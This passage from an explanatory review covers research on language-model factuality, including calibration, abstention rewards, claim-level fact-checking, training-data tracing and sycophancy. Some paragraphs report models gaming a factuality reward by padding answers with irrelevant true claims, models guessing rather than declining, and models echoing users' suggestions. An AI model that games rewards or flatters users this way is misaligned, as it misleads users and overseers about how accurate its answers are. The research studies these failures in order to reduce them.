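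It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores, which is plausible, but their experiment changed how finished models were scored, not how they were trained. Developers can penalise wrong answers in training however public benchmarks score them. GPT-5 mini declines to answer much more often than o4-mini, even though most benchmarks give no credit for declining.

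### Calibration after fine-tuning

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, which favours calibration. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, does not favour calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

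Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute this to reinforcement learning. If one answer scores slightly better than the others, repeated updates raise its probability until it is close to 100%, even when the evidence for it is weak. To test this explanation, they trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each. One used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; one used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning; and one used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

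When the answer was a label, such as a multiple-choice option, the researchers took its probability as the model's confidence. For trivia and maths questions, they used a variant of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options. The table shows averages over seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3 points |
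| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4 points |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5 points |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7 points |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the table only partly supports this. Calibration error fell with both methods, and only DPO worsened the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

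The improved confidence estimates were useful for deciding when to search. On trivia questions, the researchers had a program retrieve documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the fine-tuned model and a threshold of 70%, the program searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them. The original model's confidence was nearly always very high or very low, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%.

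### Rewarding fair odds

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward accuracy alone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence *q*, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score of that answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. At *p* = 0.6, for example, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while 100% earns 0.20 and 0% earns nothing.

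A model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p*² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and marking it "0% sure", because a wrong answer never earns more than zero.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Reinforcement learning on accuracy alone left a calibration error of 37 points, and RLCR reduced it to 3 with almost no change in accuracy. On maths problems, the error fell from 26 points to 10. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it is harder to apply to essays or disputed questions.

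A simpler approach gives a fixed reward for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns *t*, a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. This sets the same threshold as the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, the developer must choose the reward, and so how cautious the model will be, whereas a stated confidence lets each user choose a threshold.

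### Training on what the model already believes

If reliable reference text contains facts a model doesn't already know, fine-tuning on it to improve accuracy may also teach the model to make statements that its own knowledge doesn't support. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on reference text with fine-tuning on text the model had written itself, using three models with about 7 billion parameters.

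For each of some 7,200 people, the researchers took the opening of the person's Wikipedia page and had the model write ten biographies. They split these texts into single claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The external filter kept claims that a separate entailment model judged to follow from the Wikipedia page. The internal filter kept claims that a probe on the model's activations classified as true. Another language model combined the remaining claims into text. If no claims remained, the training example became a refusal. After fine-tuning, each model wrote biographies of 932 other people. The table shows the share of claims in these biographies that Wikipedia supported.

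| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 42.6% | Not tested |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The most accurate models were trained on claims that they had written and the probe had accepted, even though this text contained more errors than Wikipedia. This method beat training on the reference text by 12 to 37 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and subject, across tests that also covered plot summaries and medical terms.

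Much of the improvement over the original models came from writing less. The original Mistral model made 63 claims per biography and declined 1% of the requests. After the most successful training, it made about 11 claims and declined 29%. The version trained on Wikipedia is a fairer comparison, because the researchers matched the length of the training texts. It also behaved similarly, making about ten claims and declining 27%.

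"Believes" here means only that the probe accepted a claim. The researchers trained the probes on the external filter's verdicts for a separate group of people, so the method still needs some reference text. The probes may detect stored knowledge rather than belief, but that could suit this purpose. A model that learns to write only claims resembling its stored knowledge should make fewer things up, although it will also keep repeating any stored errors.

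Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect in school maths. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original worked solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

### Dropping doubtful claims until a guarantee holds

A developer can also edit a model's answers without changing the model. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to delete doubtful claims so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the remaining answer contains no false claims.

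The method needs a set of questions, say 99, whose answers people have checked claim by claim. A program gives every claim a confidence score, for example the share of repeated answers that agree with it, and records the highest score of any false claim in each answer. It sorts these 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as the threshold. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

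The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that this claim scores no higher than the threshold, so that the program deletes it and every other false claim. The number of checked answers and the threshold's place in the list change with the error rate, but the argument works for any scoring method, even a crude one.

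The assumption that new questions resemble the old ones is called exchangeability, and it is easy to break. A threshold set on biographies of famous people gives no guarantee for biographies of obscure people, or for medical questions. The 90% is also an average over all questions, so the rate could be 98% on easy subjects and 60% on hard ones.

With a crude score, the program deletes more of the answer. In the Moon example, suppose the threshold is 0.82 and the claims about the diameter, the orbit and the twelve astronauts score above 0.9, while the date of the last departure scores 0.75. The program deletes the date, although it is true. It could even delete everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto report that on biographies, general questions and maths problems, they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original output.

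### Accuracy, errors and refusals in recent models

Factuality benchmarks differ in how they treat a refusal. The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, averages accuracy over questions that require memory, web search, supplied documents or images. Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. This average doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals.

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Google researchers released in 2025, uses a score called F1. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

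F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Another guess raises this score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the original test, 55.6%, so it would have gained on average from any guess more than about 28% likely to be right. The score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are probably wrong.

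AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is stricter. It has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. When it came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored 13. It answered a little over half of the questions correctly, more than any earlier model, but seldom declined to answer the rest. About 41% of its responses were wrong, and only about 6% were refusals or partial answers.

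These results show that a model can lead on both accuracy and a penalised score while still guessing on nearly every question it can't answer correctly. They are almost a year old, and Google and Anthropic have both released newer models, so the results don't rank today's systems.

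## Does knowing where an answer came from help to judge whether it is true?

A model that declines to answer or gives well-calibrated probabilities still relies on what it has stored, so it can repeat a stored error with full confidence. A reliable source that supports an answer is direct evidence, from outside the model, that the answer is true. Knowing what caused an answer helps less directly. It can show whether a model's agreement counts as evidence, and it can help explain a known error.

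### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so programs that check one against sources first split it up. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divides an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts the model didn't decline to answer. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023, a sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a test that accepts or rejects whole sentences would give them no credit.

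In the main experiment, human raters checked every fact in biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The automatic version uses a language model to split the text into facts, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and asks a model whether the fact is true or false. Min and colleagues also tried the last step without the passages. The table shows the scores with ChatGPT as the judge.

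| Biographies by | Human raters | ChatGPT without passages | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT judged the facts in its own biographies from memory, it accepted about 90% of them, although Wikipedia supported only 58%. Checking the facts against retrieved passages removed most of this excess. These models are old, but the comparison shows how much a source can improve a model's own judgment. The mere presence of a citation did not help, since PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

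The automatic score came within 2 points of the human one when the best judge was chosen for each model. This is weak evidence that individual verdicts were right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 facts are true, a judge that rejects 15 true ones and accepts 15 false ones reports 60% and is wrong 30 times. Labelling InstructGPT's facts at random would have given a score only 7.5 points off, because its true score was close to half. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but its errors mostly went in one direction, so its totals were often worse.

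FActScore also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England was almost entirely accurate but would confuse readers, because it covered her removal from the line of succession but not how she regained her place and became queen.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches the web instead of Wikipedia, so it works on more subjects. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into facts, write search queries for each fact and judge it from the results. Before searching, SAFE rewrites vague references, so that "she won it twice" names the person and the prize, and drops facts that aren't relevant to the question.

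Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The raters had worked from Wikipedia, which may explain some of their mistakes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three raters with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them, FActScore on 70.0%, and the paper's own method on 89.3%. SAFE took almost half an hour and cost $0.49 per answer.

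### Errors in the check

Some errors arise before the search begins. Annotators for *VeriFact* (2025) examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% of them incomplete, often because the rewriting had dropped necessary context. SAFE also missed some facts entirely, extracting an average of 24.5 per answer and missing 1.24. If an incomplete fact means something different from the original sentence, SAFE checks a claim that the model never made.

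*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent examination. It used VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only claims a search could verify and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%.

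Among the claims on which both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Finding a supporting page is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search returns nothing useful. The two people also counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence didn't settle it, so even their audit measured support rather than truth.

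When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two runs of splitting the same answers into claims produced identical lists less than half the time.

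These flaws matter more when developers train models to score well. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five training methods reported to improve factuality and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None substantially improved on the original model. One method rewarded any supported claim, relevant or not, so a model could raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements. Another had the highest precision of all, but its answers were so short that they averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography. The researchers trained each method only once, with smaller budgets than the original papers used, so the methods may do better at full scale.

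### How often a fact appears in the training data

How often a subject appears in the training data is a different kind of clue, because models tend to answer more accurately about subjects that appear often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on trivia questions with around ten such documents to more than 55% on those with around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

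Long answers are also less accurate on rarer topics. Min and colleagues found that 80% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported for the people mentioned most often in the training data they examined, but only 16% for the people mentioned least. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it uses web search. These results fit the argument that models must guess about facts that appear only once in their training data.

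Such a count describes the question, but a reader needs to know about the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple counts of word sequences could identify wrong answers. They indexed RedPajama, a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, and put three sets of questions to two models trained on it, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, and shorter sequences from the answers, appeared in the corpus.

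On the two sets of open questions, answers were slightly more accurate when the question's wording was more familiar (AUROC about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance). The average probability of the answer's tokens predicted accuracy better on every set. Very common answers were often wrong, apparently because the model had defaulted to stock phrases.

Counts worked much better on CoQA, where the model copies a short answer from a given passage. Answers that appeared often in the corpus were much more likely to be right. But this held mainly when answers had to match the reference word for word, and less under a more lenient test. Longer answers are rarer in the corpus and less likely to match a short reference exactly, so the counts may partly have predicted matching wording rather than truth.

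Adding the counts to token probabilities improved a small classifier's accuracy only a little on two of the sets. On the third, NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, although a single cutoff on the token probability had reached 64%. Part of the gain came from detecting a formatting error in which the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. Exact counts also miss rewordings, and 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never appeared in the corpus.

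A rough count may still be good enough for deciding when to search. Mallen and colleagues (2023), who created the PopQA questions, had a program retrieve documents only for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses the training corpus instead of page views. It searches when the names in a question are rare in the corpus, and again when the model writes a sentence linking two names that never appear together there. On questions that require several steps, it beat earlier methods of deciding when to search by 5 to 12 points with OLMo 2 models. But two names can appear together often without being related in the way the model claims. The false sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would pass the test, and readings of internal activations also tend to miss this kind of error.

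### Repeated falsehoods and copied reports

Common mistakes also appear often in training data. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, which made the models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Still, a larger model that imitates its training text more closely will also imitate the mistakes in it. An answer to one of these questions may appear often in the training data only because many people believe something false.

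Documents that make the same claim may not be separate pieces of evidence for it. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source that confirms the claim makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. A second, independent source multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, and ten independent sources bring them to about a million to one. If the other nine copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1.

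This problem especially affects searches for exact matches. In an example from Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, an OLMo model generates a sentence saying that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence in ten training documents. Ai2 suggests that readers can be more confident in the claim if they confirm that the documents come from trusted sources. But the sentence was probably copied from one document to another or from a common source, so ten trusted documents may be only slightly better evidence than one. OLMoTrace also shows at most ten documents per match, so the sentence may occur in more.

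The documents are still useful as leads. For most pretraining documents, the reader can find the original web page's address and check the context and the publisher. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, present fact-checking as one of its uses. However, a match supports a claim only after someone has read the page and judged its source.

### When a model agrees with the user

A model's agreement with a user can also be evidence that the user is right, depending on what caused it. Suppose a user suggests answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets half of them right, and the model would get 80% right without the suggestions. If the user's errors and the model's are unrelated, the questions divide as follows.

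| Model's answer without the suggestion | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the suggestion | 40 | 10 |
| Different from the suggestion | 10 | 40 |

A model that ignores the suggestions agrees with the user 50 times, and the user is right in 40 of these cases, so its agreement raises the chance that a suggestion is right from 50% to 80%. A model that echoes every suggestion agrees all 100 times, and the user is right in 50, so its agreement leaves that chance at 50%. Both models can give the same answer in the same words, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model ignored the suggestion or echoed it.

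The removal test shows which row of the table a question belongs in. If the echoing model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, the question belongs in the first row, and the suggestion has an 80% chance of being right. If the suggestion changed the answer, the question belongs in the second row and the chance is 20%, so a user who learns this should trust the suggestion less than before asking.

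A model's own report of what influenced it could provide some of this information. If the echoing model correctly named 80% of the suggestions that changed its answer and wrongly named 20% of those that didn't, the suggestion would be right 68% of the time when the model reported no influence and 32% of the time when it reported one. Models trained with CREDIT came close to this on answers that matched a suggestion, but most commercial models did not.

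Whether a user's influence on an answer is a bad sign depends on how reliable the user is. If an expert who is right 90% of the time changes the model's answer, the expert's suggestion still has a 69% chance of being right. Similarly, when a reliable retrieved page overrides a model's outdated memory, the answer depends entirely on the page and is more likely to be true as a result. Knowing what caused an answer therefore helps to judge whether it is true only if we can also estimate how reliable that cause is.

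### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A model would need less outside checking if it gave more weight to reliable sources during training. Two sets of experiments suggest that models can learn to do something like this.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. They fine-tuned a model on statements of who each alias was, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement was tagged with one of two random strings. Statements with one tag agreed with the answers, and statements with the other contradicted them. They then fine-tuned the model on statements about new aliases, with both tags but no questions.

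When asked about the new aliases, the model more often gave answers that matched the statements whose tag had been reliable before. Nothing in the second round showed which tag to believe, so the model must have learned the difference in the first. The effect was generally stronger in larger models. But the experiment used artificial tags that were consistently reliable or unreliable. A real newspaper is right about some things and wrong about others, and a model may rarely see the correct answer next to a publisher's name.

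In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained language models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text covered people whose biographies appeared repeatedly, and the rest covered so many people that the model saw each one too rarely to memorise. Including this second group, the "junk", sharply reduced how much the model learned about the first. Adding a label such as a web domain to the start of the useful texts recovered much of the loss, even though nobody told the model which label marked useful text. When each person in the first group appeared 100 times, the improvement was about tenfold.

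However, the junk in this experiment wasn't false. The model learned which label came with repeated facts, and a site can repeat falsehoods too. Neither study shows that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to distinguish accurate websites from inaccurate ones. The experiment with tags comes closer, because its unreliable statements contradicted other text, but the model still learned which source agreed with the rest of its data. If most of the data were wrong about something, the same process would favour the sources that repeated the mistake.

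### Tracing an error

Knowing what caused an answer becomes more useful once someone knows that the answer is false. In the same article on OLMoTrace, Ai2 describes a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that claimed its knowledge ended in August 2023. Ai2 knew this was false because the pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace matched part of the claim, including the phrase "my last update in August 2023", to examples in the post-training data, which is used to teach a model how to respond to users. A search for pages about the model would probably not have found these examples.

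Ai2 then removed text containing cutoff dates from the post-training data of its 32-billion-parameter model. It wrote that the earlier 13-billion-parameter model "may" have learned the claim from the matching examples, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. A firmer test would be to retrain the earlier model without those examples and ask it again, but Ai2 did not report doing so. The trace also didn't show that the date was false. Ai2 could recognise the error only because it had its own record of the training data.

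Even a correct date might mislead users. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research by Cheng, Marone and colleagues, who found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match the age of the information it learned. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain many older copies of the same material, so a model may have learned mostly from outdated versions.

"Tracing" in *HART* (Liang, 2026) starts with passages that people or another program have already marked as false. HART assigns each one a type of error, such as a wrong entity, and a supposed mechanism, such as overgeneralisation, then looks for a document that shows what is true. The documents come from Wikipedia and official websites, not from the model's training data. This kind of tracing therefore finds evidence against a claim rather than the claim's origin, although the paper describes it as causal.

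Liang built the dataset from long answers by two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the errors, ChatGPT 5.1 selected evidence, and people corrected samples of the labels. HART ranked a suitable document first for 80% of Qwen's errors and 75% of Mistral's, compared with 11% and 10% for the keyword search BM25. Both methods searched a collection of only 34,943 documents, gathered from the evidence attached to the dataset's errors, so finding the right document on the open web would be much harder.

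The results on mechanisms are weaker than they look. The classifier identified the labelled mechanism 83% of the time, but one label, a tendency to fabricate, applied to 84% of the errors from both models, so always choosing it would have done about as well. The labels also come from reading the text, and nobody changed the models' inputs, training data or activations to test whether the supposed mechanism had caused the error.

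### Answers with no single source

Many answers combine facts from several documents. For example, a model might conclude that two composers could have met because their separate biographies place them both in Vienna in 1785. Neither biography supports the conclusion alone, so a program that checks it against one document at a time may reject it. Removing either biography might change the answer, but that wouldn't show that the model's reasoning was sound.

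Raters sometimes mark a claim as unsupported because a page doesn't mention it. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, and the raters marked this as unsupported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Errors of this kind, which the raters could find only by reading a whole page, made up 23% of a sample of 30 from PerplexityAI. Judging a claim this way is reasonable if Wikipedia would almost certainly include the fact, but risky if the fact is minor. In the same sample, raters had wrongly marked 10% of the facts as unsupported, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page.

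The problem is worse for a new discovery, because no page states it yet. FActScore and SAFE can only label it unsupported, as they would a made-up claim. A list of the documents that influenced the model might show where its ideas came from, but it couldn't show that the result is right. Someone would have to check the proof or run the experiment.

Researchers also lack a shared way to measure how well one kind of evidence predicts another. No published benchmark appears to score the same answers on what caused them, whether sources support them, and whether they are true, though several cover two of the three.

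| Test | Cause | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | No | Yes, by entailment | Yes, against reference answers |
| FActScore | No | Yes, by Wikipedia | Only as far as Wikipedia is right |
| The CREDIT experiments | Yes, by removing inputs | No | Yes, the right answers are known |
| The TrackStar experiments | Estimated from one training step | Yes, by entailment | Partly, in a separate look at wrong answers |

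The TrackStar experiments come closest to answering this question, but they did not test whether the documents that influenced an answer predicted its accuracy. The CREDIT experiments provide the most direct evidence of cause, but most of their inputs were bare suggestions, with nothing that could support an answer.
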